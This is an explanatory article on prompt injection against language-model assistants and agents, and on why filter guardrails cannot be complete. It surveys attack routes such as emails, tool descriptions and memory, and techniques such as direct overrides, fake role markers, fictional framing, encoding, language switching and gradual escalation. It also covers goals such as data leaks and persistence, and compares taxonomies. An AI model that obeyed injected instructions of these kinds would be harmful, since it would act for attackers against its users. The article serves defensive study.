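# Prompt injection and semantic drift: why software guardrails for AI cannot be complete

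## What are prompt injections, guardrails and semantic drift?

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The text can arrive through a chat box or in an email, web page or file that the model processes on someone's behalf. Companies that build products on language models try to stop prompt injections with guardrails, which are software controls around a model meant to keep its inputs, outputs or actions within a policy. Many guardrails are filters, which read a text and either allow or block it.

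Filters face two lasting difficulties. Attackers keep writing new injections, and the words in requests and policies change in meaning or usage, which is called semantic drift. The way a language model takes in text helps explain the first difficulty.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models, says "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". The user of a chat product sees a conversation between separate parties, but software joins the messages, each with a role such as user or assistant, into one long string. Special control tokens mark where each message begins and which role it has.

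These markers are a convention the model learns in training. Two models trained from the same base model can use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that either will perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If a developer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

OpenAI (2025) documented a five-role message format for its gpt-oss models. The system message holds basic settings such as the current date, the developer message holds the instructions of whoever built the product, and the other three roles cover the user's input, the model's output and the results of tools. If instructions conflict, the model should rank them in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a call to a weather function and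 stops. Ordinary software runs the function and appends the result to the string as a tool message. The model then runs again over the whole string, which now contains both the developer's instructions and the weather report.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the ranking is one of privilege: the model should treat a tool result as information, never as a command. Training makes a model more likely to respect that ranking, but next-token prediction does not enforce it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'".

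Suppose a developer has instructed an office assistant to help staff with their mail, and a user asks it to summarise the latest message from the caterer. The mail tool returns three sentences. In the first two, the caterer confirms lunch for forty people on Thursday and asks for final numbers by noon on Tuesday. The third is an instruction to any assistant that summarises the email to add that the caterer is the best in town.

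A good summary gives the booking and the deadline, and perhaps mentions that the email contains a request aimed at assistants. If the injection works, the summary ends by praising the caterer in the assistant's own voice, and the user cannot tell from it that the caterer wrote that line. This does little harm. But the same kind of injection can work on an assistant that can send mail as well as read it, and the third sentence could contain a request for something more harmful.

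The deadline is also a request, and it belongs in the summary. Emails are full of requests, and a program that removed them all would make the mail useless. The third sentence is a problem because the caterer has no authority over the assistant, which is a fact about the sender more than about the wording.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a text into French but obeyed a line in the text instead. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which a visitor types database code into a form on a website and the site pastes it into its own database command. Developers were assembling GPT-3 prompts in the same way, by joining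 strings. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats it as code. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that it looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build on the current architecture.

In those first examples, the hostile text went straight into the prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks in which the user is innocent and someone else supplies the hostile text. They called this indirect prompt injection, drew up its first taxonomy, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. Bing Chat had a sidebar that could summarise the page a user was viewing, and text hidden from the user on that page could change the sidebar's behaviour. An attacker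 can also email hostile text to someone whose assistant reads their inbox.

The user types a direct injection into the model, while an indirect injection sits in content that the model reads. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes them by attacker, who is the primary user in a direct injection and a third party in an indirect one. The third party controls a document or page that the model will process, and the user is often the victim.

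A jailbreak is a prompt by which the user gets a model to produce what its provider forbids. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) says that a jailbreak defeats the intent of the model's designer, while a prompt injection defeats the user's. This distinction fits indirect injection well but direct injection less well, because in a direct injection the user is the attacker. NIST handles the overlap by defining a jailbreak by its aim, which is to get round restrictions on output, and a direct injection by its means, which is to add instructions to a prompt that already holds more trusted ones. Someone who gets a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions and write limericks has made a direct injection but not a jailbreak, because no provider forbids limericks.

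Not everyone uses these definitions. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only if it impersonates a more privileged role. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of software risks many security teams follow, has changed its own definition. According to SC Media, it tied the term closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and by 2025 had widened it to any prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

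The difference between jailbreaks and injections matters when reading test results, because many studies of filters cover both. Nasr and colleagues examined twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and some against injections. They tested the jailbreak defences with a collection of harmful requests and the injection defences with other benchmarks, including one that places the attack in tool results. They warn that the results are not necessarily comparable across defences. A filter can be expected to perform differently on the two kinds of attack, because a jailbreak often asks for something recognisably dangerous, while an injected request to forward a file looks like office work. Its results on one kind are therefore weak evidence about the other, and a failure rate is hard to use if the study doesn't say which kind it measured.

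### How a filter reaches its decision

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guardrails, which act from outside the model while the system runs, from training methods, which change the model itself. In this sense, a filter in front of a model is a guardrail, but the model's learned refusal of certain requests is not.

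The simplest filter is a pattern list, which blocks any text containing certain words, phrases or character patterns. It takes little computation, and anyone can see why it blocked something. But it misses attacks that use different wording, and David C advises developers to be wary of it for that reason. It would let the caterer's email through, because the third sentence contains no stock phrase, but would block a computer security newsletter that quotes one.

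A trained classifier learns from examples that people have marked as attacks or harmless. It then gives any text a score, say between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the text resembles the attacks. The developer picks a threshold, and the filter blocks every text that scores at or above it. The caterer's email might score 0.4, in which case a threshold of 0.3 would block it and a threshold of 0.5 would let it through.

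The third method gives the job to a second language model, the judge, which receives the policy in ordinary language together with the text and writes a verdict. A developer can change the policy by rewriting a paragraph, without retraining the model, and the judge can take account of context that a phrase list ignores. But the verdict depends on how the policy is worded. For example, it is unclear whether a ban on "instructions to the assistant" covers a request for a compliment. The judge is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because it receives the policy and the suspicious text as one sequence of tokens. Willison pointed out in his first post on the subject that a detector that runs on prompts needs a prompt that an attacker cannot subvert. NIST adds that such detectors may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

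An output check examines what the model has produced, either text for the user or a proposed action, before it leaves the system. It may use any of the methods above, or something more mechanical. For instance, to stop a model from leaking its developer's instructions, a program can search the output for runs of words from those instructions. In the caterer's case, an output check has little to detect, because a summary that praises a caterer breaks no rule. If the model had instead tried to send the guest list to an unknown address, a simple rule about recipients could have caught it, whatever the email's wording.

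### Two errors and a threshold

A filter's miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of attacks it lets through. Its false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal despite the defence. An attack that gets past the filter can still fail if the model doesn't follow it.

In this invented example, a classifier screens 1,100 emails, of which 100 contain an injection and 1,000 are harmless, and the developer tries three thresholds.

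| Threshold | Attacks let through (of 100) | Attacks that reach their goal (of 100) | Harmless emails blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 150 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the miss rate is 10%, the attack success rate is 4% and the false alarm rate is 4%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 cuts the miss rate to 3% but raises the false alarm rate to 15%. The caterer's email, which scores 0.4, gets through at the two higher thresholds but not at the lowest.

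The trade-off is general. Write *s*(*x*) for the score of a text *x* and *t* for the threshold. Then

- miss rate = P(*s*(*x*) < *t*, given that *x* is an attack)
- false alarm rate = P(*s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, given that *x* is harmless)

As the threshold *t* rises, the miss rate rises or stays level, and the false alarm rate falls or stays level. Both can be zero at once only if every attack scores higher than every harmless text. Where the scores overlap, moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, and only a classifier whose scores overlap less can reduce both. A miss rate is therefore of little use without the false alarm rate, because a filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

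Attack success rates need similar care because studies calculate them differently. Some report the share of individual attempts that succeed. Others allow several attempts at each task and report the share of tasks in which at least one works, which gives a higher figure for the same defence.

Both errors can turn up in one incident. Willison described a case in August 2026 involving Auto Mode, a control that uses a classifier to vet the commands of a coding agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. The classifier allowed a command that started a malicious program. Claude then noticed the compromise and tried to stop the program, and the classifier blocked the command that would have done so. (A reader pointed out that this was not a classic prompt injection, so the labelling problem appears here as well.)

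### Semantic drift, and what more data can settle

Semantic drift is a change in what words, requests or policy terms mean or are used for, so that a filter's old decisions no longer fit. Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" on 6 February 2025 for one way of programming with AI. By 19 March, Willison (2025) was already objecting, in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, that people used the term for all AI-assisted programming. If a company had banned vibe coding in February, many readers would have taken the same rule to cover far more six weeks later.

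Drift is one reason to distinguish between kinds of uncertainty in a filter's error rates. One kind is ordinary sampling error, which more testing reduces. If a filter misses 10 of 100 test attacks, the measured miss rate is 10%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.5% to 17%. With 1,000 misses in 10,000 attacks, the interval narrows to roughly 9.4% to 10.6%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as much data. More training examples may also improve the classifier itself.

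That interval, however, applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the test set. An attacker's next message is not drawn that way, since the attacker may write it precisely because the older ones stopped working. NIST notes that evaluations measure vulnerability at a particular moment and that the assessment may change when new attacks appear. For agents, meaning models that act through tools, Bensalem and colleagues argue that nobody can enumerate the possible failures at design time, so testing alone cannot supply the assurance that safety-critical uses need. Drift can also change the correct answer for a text that the filter has already handled.

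A filter can also misclassify text that it has processed many times in exactly the same form. For example, "Please forward this to the accounts team" is routine from a colleague but may be an attack from a stranger after an invoice. A filter that receives only the sentence must give the same verdict both times. If one copy in five is an attack, the filter either misses that one or blocks the other four, and a million more copies would only make the one-in-five estimate more exact. This part of the uncertainty is irreducible for any filter that works on the text alone, even with more data, more rules or a better classifier. Knowing who sent the sentence might remove it, but that information is not in the text.

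## Which kinds of prompt injection are known?

Whether a text is an injection can depend on the user's task as well as the sender. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a request to send a completed report to some address. An assistant that acts on the request has followed an injection if the user wanted only a summary, but not if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. Chang and colleagues therefore classify each injection together with the user's task and the system that reads it, whereas earlier lists mostly described the attacker's text alone.

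These lists differ a great deal, but most entries describe the route by which the text reaches the model, the technique used to write it, or the attacker's goal. In the caterer's email, the route is an email, the technique is a plain request, and the goal is a corrupted summary. The caterer could change any one of these and keep the other two, for example by putting the same request on a web page or writing it in Portuguese.

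### Routes into the model

Every route for prompt injection except the user's own prompt is indirect. Shared documents work much like the web pages and emails that Greshake and colleagues studied in 2023, since the attacker only has to write something the model will later read.

A prompt injection can reach a model through a tool's result, such as the text of a web page that a search returns, or through the tool's description. Software has to put the description into the model's context before the model can call the tool, and an outsider may have written it. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that introduces a taxonomy called PIAtlas, traces the name "tool poisoning" for attacks through the description to an April 2025 notice from the security company Invariant Labs about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models. A filter that screens only tool results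 misses these attacks because it never receives the description.

Some assistants also keep notes from one conversation to the next. An injection stored in this memory can act weeks later, when the original page or email is no longer in view. *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)*, a July 2025 paper, proposed a new class for encoded instructions that lie dormant in memory until some condition triggers them. Chang and colleagues point out that a stored rule may return to the model's context as trusted guidance, even though it came from an untrusted source.

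Images and audio can also carry instructions if the model accepts those inputs. A filter that reads only text will miss words in a picture unless other software extracts them first. Damianakis and Psounis treat such words like any other text and regard the picture as a means of delivery. Their taxonomy leaves out images or sounds that an attacker has altered to influence the model without readable words.

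Messages that arrive by the same route can also be trusted to different degrees. If a company treats email from its own staff as trusted and all other email as untrusted, a dishonest employee's email escapes the restrictions that would apply to a stranger's. An attacker can also split an injection across two web pages, so that the first gives half of the instructions and sends the model to the second for the rest. Chang and colleagues call this a multi-payload attack. A filter that examines pages one at a time may miss the attack, because each page can seem harmless on its own.

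### Techniques

Damianakis and Psounis derive six classes of technique from a simplified account of what a model does before it acts on an instruction. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against its existing instructions, weighs any reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation, and chooses a form of response. They stress that this account describes the model's behavior, not its architecture. An attacker can interfere at each of these steps without changing the request itself.

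The oldest technique is the direct override, in which an attacker instructs the model to disregard its earlier instructions and follow new ones. It exploits the fact that models are trained to follow instructions but only weakly separate them from data. Goodside's examples of September 2022 were overrides, and Perez and Ribeiro studied the technique in a paper later that year. According to *AttackEval* (2026), direct overrides are easy to filter because they are so simple, though subtle phrasings still get past keyword filters.

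An attacker can imitate an authority in two ways. One is to counterfeit the format of a trusted message, such as with false role markers, an invented assistant reply or a fake tool result. This exploits the convention, learned in training, that text in a certain format comes from a certain party. The other is to claim in prose to be, say, the user's manager, which exploits the deference to authority that models learn from human writing. Both were in use by 2023. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 20 attack templates from Greshake and colleagues' work of that year and found counterfeit structure in 85% and social pressure of some kind in 30%. The two methods require different defences. Software can strip false markers from an email mechanically, but it can't strip every claim to be the finance director, because some of those claims are true.

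An attacker can also present a request as a step in the user's task. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to fix a problem reported in a public software project. If the attacker wrote the report, it can describe fetching private files as part of the fix. Agents are vulnerable to this because they often have to learn from outside content what their task involves. It is hard to say who documented the technique first, but AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tests from 2024, includes a template that adds a step before the user's task. Filters have trouble detecting the malicious step because it concerns the same subject as the legitimate ones.

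Fictional framing moves the request into a story, a game, a simulation or an invented persona, where complying seems normal. It exploits the model's skill at role-play and the fact that its refusals are tied to the assistant role it learned in training. Researchers were already sorting such jailbreaks into patterns in 2023, and the personas later appeared in injections. In professional framing, the attacker instead offers a real-world purpose, such as an audit or a safety test. Damianakis and Psounis classify a fictional world as scenario framing and a professional pretext as social engineering. Professional pretexts are probably harder to filter, because some requests that mention an audit come from people who are carrying one out.

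Attackers can disguise an instruction so that a filter misses it but the model can still follow it. They may encode, misspell or reword the instruction, bury it in irrelevant material or write it as computer code. HackAPrompt, a 2023 prompt-hacking competition, already listed obfuscation among its techniques. Chang and colleagues note that encoding does not guarantee success, because a filter may reject anything that looks encoded. Such a filter raises false alarms when users have legitimate reasons to send code or encoded data.

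Attackers can exploit the same gap by switching to another language, since many detectors are trained mainly on English. HouYi, an attack method that Liu and colleagues published in June 2023, included language switching. Unlike encoded text, a foreign language is not suspicious in itself, and a company with customers in several countries can't block it.

### Gradual escalation and optimised strings

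Gradual escalation spreads an attack over several messages. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, describes the form that Russinovich and colleagues named Crescendo, which they circulated in 2024 and formally published in 2025. The attacker begins with an acceptable question, then refers back to the model's replies and asks for a little more each time. This exploits both the model's tendency to stay consistent with the conversation so far and filters that score each message separately. If a filter blocks scores of 0.5 and above, ten messages that each score 0.2 will all get through.

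A filter that reads the whole conversation has a better chance, but it still has to identify the turn at which the exchange became unacceptable, and there may be no obvious one. Escalation mostly suits direct attackers, who see each reply before they write the next message, whereas someone who poisons a web page usually gets no reply. Damianakis and Psounis class Crescendo as commitment, the persuasion technique of getting someone to agree to small requests before large ones. But they label each turn separately and treat the sequence as part of how the attack is delivered, so a test set built from their labels could include every type of turn and still contain no escalating conversation.

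In the last technique, a program writes the text by trying many strings and keeping those that make the desired reply more likely. Zou and colleagues published the best-known version in July 2023. Their program used the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output. The resulting strings often look like gibberish, yet they change what the model does, because a model's response to tokens need not match any meaning a person would find in them. A list of forbidden phrases won't catch these strings, but a perplexity filter may, since it flags text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. Other search programs produce fluent sentences, however, so "machine-optimised" describes how an attacker found a text more than how it looks.

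Attackers usually combine techniques. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 4,663 attack templates from thirteen public benchmarks, and one of them independently labelled a sample to check the model's labels. The median template used three techniques from two of their six classes. In the sixth class, output coercion, the attacker restricts the form of the reply, for instance by forbidding a refusal. This class rarely appeared alone, and attackers usually combined it with a direct command.

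### Goals

In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro distinguished two goals of prompt injection, hijacking the model's task and making it reveal its prompt. Models had few other powers then. Now that assistants can read private files, use tools and keep notes, it is useful to distinguish at least four goals. For example, an attacker who has planted text in an invoice may want the assistant to send a copy to an outside address (leaking data), pay the bill when the user asked only for a summary (unauthorised action), report a total of $50 when the invoice shows $500 (corrupted output), or store a rule that applies to every future invoice (persistence).

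The false total gives controls that watch an agent's actions no extra action to block, because the user asked for a summary and the assistant writes one. Similarly, an injection can change only the account number in a payment the user requested. Chang and colleagues also separate attacks that disrupt the user's task from attacks that preserve it. If an assistant sends a report to the user's supervisor as requested, but also to an attacker, it has still completed the user's task, and a check that the supervisor received the report will pass.

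The goals overlap, since persistence is usually a means to one of the others. Lists written for companies often divide the goals further. Cisco, for example, includes fraud and distributing malware among the goals of indirect injection.

### Vassilev's list of ambiguities

Vassilev, who works at NIST, looks at the techniques from the filter's side. He calls ambiguity the "Achilles' heel" of modern guardrails because a filter has to interpret a request before it can apply a policy to it. His examples fall under four headings.

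The first kind disrupts pattern matching. Poetry, metaphor, rare dialects and words with several meanings can make a malicious request resemble creative writing. An elaborate fictional or professional scenario can also obscure the request's purpose. Vassilev includes Crescendo in this category.

The second kind is compositional ambiguity, or ambiguity in how a request is put together. Someone who asks how people break the encryption that banks use may want history, an academic discussion or instructions for an attack. Vassilev also includes prompts that mix plain language with ASCII art (pictures made from typed characters) and tricks that combine the richness of English with methods from conventional computer security.

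His third category, tone, covers extreme politeness, deference and emotional pleading. Such messages contain no trigger words, so they tend to pass lexical filters. He argues that they also make the model more willing to give borderline answers. The fourth category covers systems that retrieve documents to help answer a question. If some of the retrieved text is confusing, it can change how a guardrail judges the whole.

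These examples are not all ambiguous in the same way. The question about banks has several plausible readings, and a careful person who saw only that sentence couldn't choose between them either. A word drawn in ASCII art has one reading, which a filter misses only if it cannot interpret the drawing, so a better filter would help there but not with the question about banks. A polite request for something forbidden may be perfectly clear, and on Vassilev's account much of the effect of politeness is on the model. He describes the list as non-exhaustive and argues that a finite set of rules cannot cover endlessly ambiguous language, a claim for which he also offers a proof.

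### How public taxonomies classify the same attack

NIST's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning covers far more than prompt injection. According to the OECD's summary, it organises attacks by what the attacker wants to damage (availability, integrity or privacy) and by the attacker's capabilities, access and knowledge of the system. For generative AI, it adds supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents. NIST gives each kind of attack a code, and some have two. Model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the trained model itself, has two because it can make the model worse in general or wrong on chosen inputs.

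OWASP ranks risks for people who build applications. Prompt injection came first again in the 2026 edition, for which OWASP (2026) drew on hundreds of experts and thousands of recorded incidents. It ranks first more because of the experts than because of the incidents involving it, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes as relatively few. According to the security company Invicti (2026), the new entry also covers persistence in memory, the damage an injected agent can do, and cross-modal attacks, which involve media other than text. OWASP has a separate list for agents, and Respan, a software vendor, explains that a risk moves there once the model has tools, memory and effects beyond the application. The same injected text can therefore belong to either list, depending on what the developer has connected to the model.

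MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue that arranges attacks on AI systems by tactic (the attacker's goal at a given stage) and technique. Academic surveys group attacks differently. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 papers on attacks and sorts the attacks by whether the attacker produced the text using hand-made rules (heuristic) or optimisation.

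To compare the schemes, suppose the caterer uses the third sentence of the email to ask the assistant to remember to recommend the firm whenever anyone mentions lunch. The assistant summarises the email correctly and stores the instruction.

| Scheme | Main basis | Class of the lunch rule |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Attacker's objective and capabilities | Indirect prompt injection |
| OWASP | Route, spread and encoding | Prompt injection, or a risk on the separate agent list |
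| MITRE ATLAS | Tactic and technique | One or more techniques, each under a tactic |
| Wang and colleagues | How the attacker produced the text | Heuristic |
| Damianakis and Psounis | How the text works on the model | Instruction manipulation |
| Chang and colleagues | Text, user's task and system together | Untrusted source, conditional, agent modifying, task preserving, and five further labels |

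The rule would also come close to the class that *LPCI* proposed, except that the caterer hasn't encoded it. Damianakis and Psounis, by contrast, treat memory as only a new channel for a familiar kind of text, and would use the same label if the caterer had asked for a single compliment. Their approach is reasonable for deciding what a text classifier has to recognise, but Chang and colleagues' labels are more useful to a developer who must decide whether to control what the assistant may store.

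Sources differ even more in how they classify other attacks. *AttackEval* classifies a persona that replaces the model's usual role as a syntactic attack, one that works on the surface form of the text, while PIAtlas classifies it as scenario framing. Wang and colleagues' survey places an optimised string in one of its two main classes, whereas Damianakis and Psounis ignore how the attacker found the string and usually file it under obfuscation. They also exclude any attack on a model that has no developer's or user's instructions to override, while NIST, OWASP and ATLAS cover jailbreaks as well. ATLAS has a separate category for counterfeit formatting, but Damianakis and Psounis find none in NIST's report or OWASP's entry.

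The number of known techniques depends just as much on how finely each list divides them. HackAPrompt listed 29 in 2023. PIAtlas has 34 techniques with 131 sub-techniques, and CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* names more than 185. The difference between these totals therefore doesn't show that attackers invented 150 techniques in three years.

### New classes in 2026

Most of the classes that gained attention in 2026 concern an attack's delivery, timing or use of memory. They include OWASP's cross-modal attacks and, in Chang and colleagues' taxonomy, attacks that arrive in several pieces, wait for a condition, alter the agent's memory or come from a trusted source. Not all were new, since *LPCI* had described conditional attacks through memory a year earlier. The change in 2026 was partly that researchers named these properties and built tests for them.

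Damianakis and Psounis checked their six classes against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they assigned 779 of the categories to their classes and set the other 709 aside as matters of delivery, goal or some other axis. They would also set aside a new attack that depends on a new delivery route, so the six classes would look complete even if no existing filter could detect that attack. They call the six classes a heuristic approximation and state what evidence would lead them to add another.

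### What a taxonomy can do for testing

A taxonomy is most useful for finding what a test leaves out. Chang and colleagues gave each of their nine dimensions two categories, such as visible or hidden, and applied them to nine public benchmarks. Two categories from different dimensions can combine in 144 ways, and 19 of these (13%) appeared in no benchmark. Of the 36 combinations that pair two less common categories, 15 were missing. A benchmark's size was a poor indicator of its variety. One contains 208,095 distinct attacks organised around only four scenarios.

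The gaps can conceal real weaknesses. Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo in which a recent model with no added defence had resisted every attack. They had another model rewrite the cases so that each attack was conditional, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of the result. Seven of the rewritten attacks succeeded. The comparison with zero somewhat favours the method, because they had chosen the model partly for its perfect record on the original cases. The sample is also small. Still, a developer who had seen only the original result would have had no sign of these failures.

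Damianakis and Psounis found a similar mismatch between benchmarks and what attackers write when they face a defence. They compared their benchmark templates with a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which attackers tried to get past the defences of a simulated email assistant. Obfuscation appeared in 5% of the benchmark templates and 69% of the competition sample, and counterfeit structure appeared in 35% and 76%. The competition figures come from a single event in which most entries failed, so they reflect what attackers tried more than what worked. A team could still use them to decide which classes of injection its tests need more examples of.

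These categories do not limit future attacks. Nine dimensions with two categories each give 512 possible descriptions, but each description fits an unlimited number of texts, and a filter that stops a hundred examples of a class may miss the next. Chang and colleagues also say that their dimensions are not exhaustive, and suggest adding the medium that carries the injection and whether the injection spreads from one agent to another.

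## Why can no list of injections be complete?

The usual argument that no list of injections can be complete has three steps. First, unlike a database, a language model does not keep commands apart from data, so developers have to recognise hostile text by its content. Second, attackers can word the same instruction in unlimited ways, so nobody can list every wording. Third, a sentence that is an attack in one organisation may be routine in another, so even a listed wording may be harmless. All of this is more or less true, but people tend to greatly overestimate how much the number of wordings proves and underestimate how much the dependence on context does.

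### Databases and language models

SQL injection is nearly thirty years old, and developers know how to prevent it. Suppose a shop's staff look up customers by surname, and the software pastes whatever they type between two quotation marks in a database command. A search for O'Brien fails because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and the rest of the name as part of the command. An attacker can deliberately type an apostrophe followed by a harmful command.

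The developer could ban apostrophes, but then nobody could look up the O'Briens, and attackers would try other characters. A parameterised query makes the ban unnecessary. It leaves a gap for the surname, and the database works out what the command does before filling the gap. After that, the database can only compare the surname with other surnames, so no hostile surname can become a command, even if there are infinitely many of them.

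David C warns that this history misleads experienced web developers into expecting a similar cure for prompt injection. A database engine carries out instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query. Engineers can enforce that difference, and some ARM processors enforce a comparable one by tagging memory with its purpose. For language models, he gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, one of which contains a hidden line asking for approval. The developer cannot confine the CV to a data-only slot, because the model uses both the instructions and the CV to predict the next token. Marking the CV as data, training the model to give it less weight and screening it for attacks can all help, but David C regards these measures as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks.

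He thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, though this is a forecast, not a proof. Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI has publicly taken a similar position since late 2025, and that most of the field now expects to contain the problem without solving it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, criticise the comparison for a different reason. They doubt that a clean boundary between instructions and data would be enough, even if someone built one. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. If the approval is genuine, the assistant should consider it. A defence that stops outside text from influencing the assistant would make it ignore real approvals as well as forged ones. A surname never needs to affect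 what a database does, but people use assistants partly to act on incoming mail.

The missing boundary therefore explains why developers fall back on recognising attacks by their content, but it does not show whether they can recognise every attack.

### One request in many wordings

An attacker who has four acceptable choices for each of eight words in a request can produce 4⁸, or 65,536, versions of it. Reordering the sentence or adding another one gives many more. Damianakis and Psounis calculate an upper limit for short texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 50-token sequences is

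100,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

If there is no limit on length, the number is infinite. This is the fact behind David C's warning about pattern lists.

Nearly all of the 10²⁵⁰ sequences are gibberish that would not help an attacker. Most texts that people write as attacks also fail. In two public competitions whose entries Damianakis and Psounis collected, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. But an attacker needs only one success, and a failed attempt often takes very little effort.

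A list of exact texts cannot cover every injection. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions, which they believe is the largest of its kind. Seven requests with 65,536 versions each would produce more texts than that.

### What a short rule can cover

Attacks don't have to be listed one text at a time, because a single rule can cover infinitely many of them. A filter that bans the word "lottery" covers every message containing it, including those nobody has written yet. Similarly, if an assistant takes only a delivery date from each supplier's form, and ordinary software rejects anything in that field that isn't a date, that rule stops every injection in the field, known or unknown, in any language.

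This objection defeats the argument from numbers, because an infinite set of attacks can have a short and complete description. David C's point about rephrasing is a sound criticism of phrase lists, but it can't show that every possible rule must fail.

The rule about dates works because no genuine delivery date looks like an instruction. Checking the last digit identifies even numbers because every even number ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and no odd number does. An email filter likewise needs a feature that all attacks have and ordinary emails lack.

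The obvious signs of an injection are unreliable. Few attacks contain any particular stock phrase, and requests are common in ordinary mail, as the caterer's deadline suggests. Remarks addressed to an AI assistant, like the caterer's third sentence, are also unreliable signs, because honest senders write them too as assistants become common. In some of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test emails, the sender merely mentions that an automatic reply from the recipient's assistant would be fine.

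The best evidence that attacks have a compact description comes from Damianakis and Psounis, who think of attacks as forming dense regions separated by gaps, with one region for each way of constructing an attack. To test this, they instructed an encoder, a model that turns text into vectors, to represent how each attack template was built rather than the request it contained. They then grouped the vectors without using their own labels. Agreement between the groups and the labels was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, so software can recover a good part of the structure from the text alone.

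However, they grouped only attacks, and a filter also needs data on where harmless text lies. A colleague's plain request to forward a file can have exactly the same structure as an attacker's. In that case, even a perfect map of the attacks would put the colleague's email in the middle of an attack region.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in general terms. A defence extracts features φ(*x*) from a text *x*, such as its words, its sentence structure or the way a model reacts to it, and decides on those features alone. If φ(*a*) = φ(*h*) for an attack *a* and a harmless text *h*, the defence must block both or allow both. An attacker whose text is blocked can keep the request and look for a wording whose features the defence allows. Better features leave less room for this, but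 the attacker still writes the text from which the defence extracts them.

### The same note in two companies

Sometimes an attack and a harmless message are the same text, as with the request to forward something to the accounts team, so no feature of the text can distinguish them. Suppose an assistant that manages calendars and files reads a calendar invitation containing the note "Once this meeting has moved, delete the draft agenda." Whether it should delete the agenda can depend as much on the user's task and the company's rules as on who sent the invitation.

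| Author of the note | User's request | Company's rule | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague who looks after the agendas | Move the meeting and deal with any notes | Staff delete old drafts | Move the meeting and delete the draft |
| The same colleague | Summarise the invitation | Staff delete old drafts | Mention the note and delete nothing |
| An outside guest who wants the draft to disappear | Move the meeting | Staff keep all drafts for seven years | Move the meeting, keep the draft and report the note |
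| A new colleague who doesn't know the rule | Move the meeting and deal with any notes | Staff keep all drafts for seven years | Move the meeting, keep the draft and explain why |

Only the outside guest is an attacker. The new colleague made an honest mistake, but obeying the note would do the same damage. If a filter that receives only the note blocks it, the first company's assistant leaves in place an old agenda that someone could print. If the filter allows the note, the second company may lose a record it has to keep. The note is also conditional, so the assistant has to check the calendar to see whether the meeting has moved.

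A longer list would not help here. The second company could add the exact sentence to its list, and the filter would then be right about the guest. But that entry would be an error if the first company bought the same filter.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how well filters distinguish nearly identical emails. They wrote 8,400 emails in pairs that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, the sender claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to act, for instance under company policy, and in the other the sender made no such claim. Neither email contained the stock vocabulary of prompt injection. They ran two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, on the emails alone and calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen email with the claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen email without it. A perfect classifier has an AUROC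 of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. The two versions had 0.43 and 0.59.

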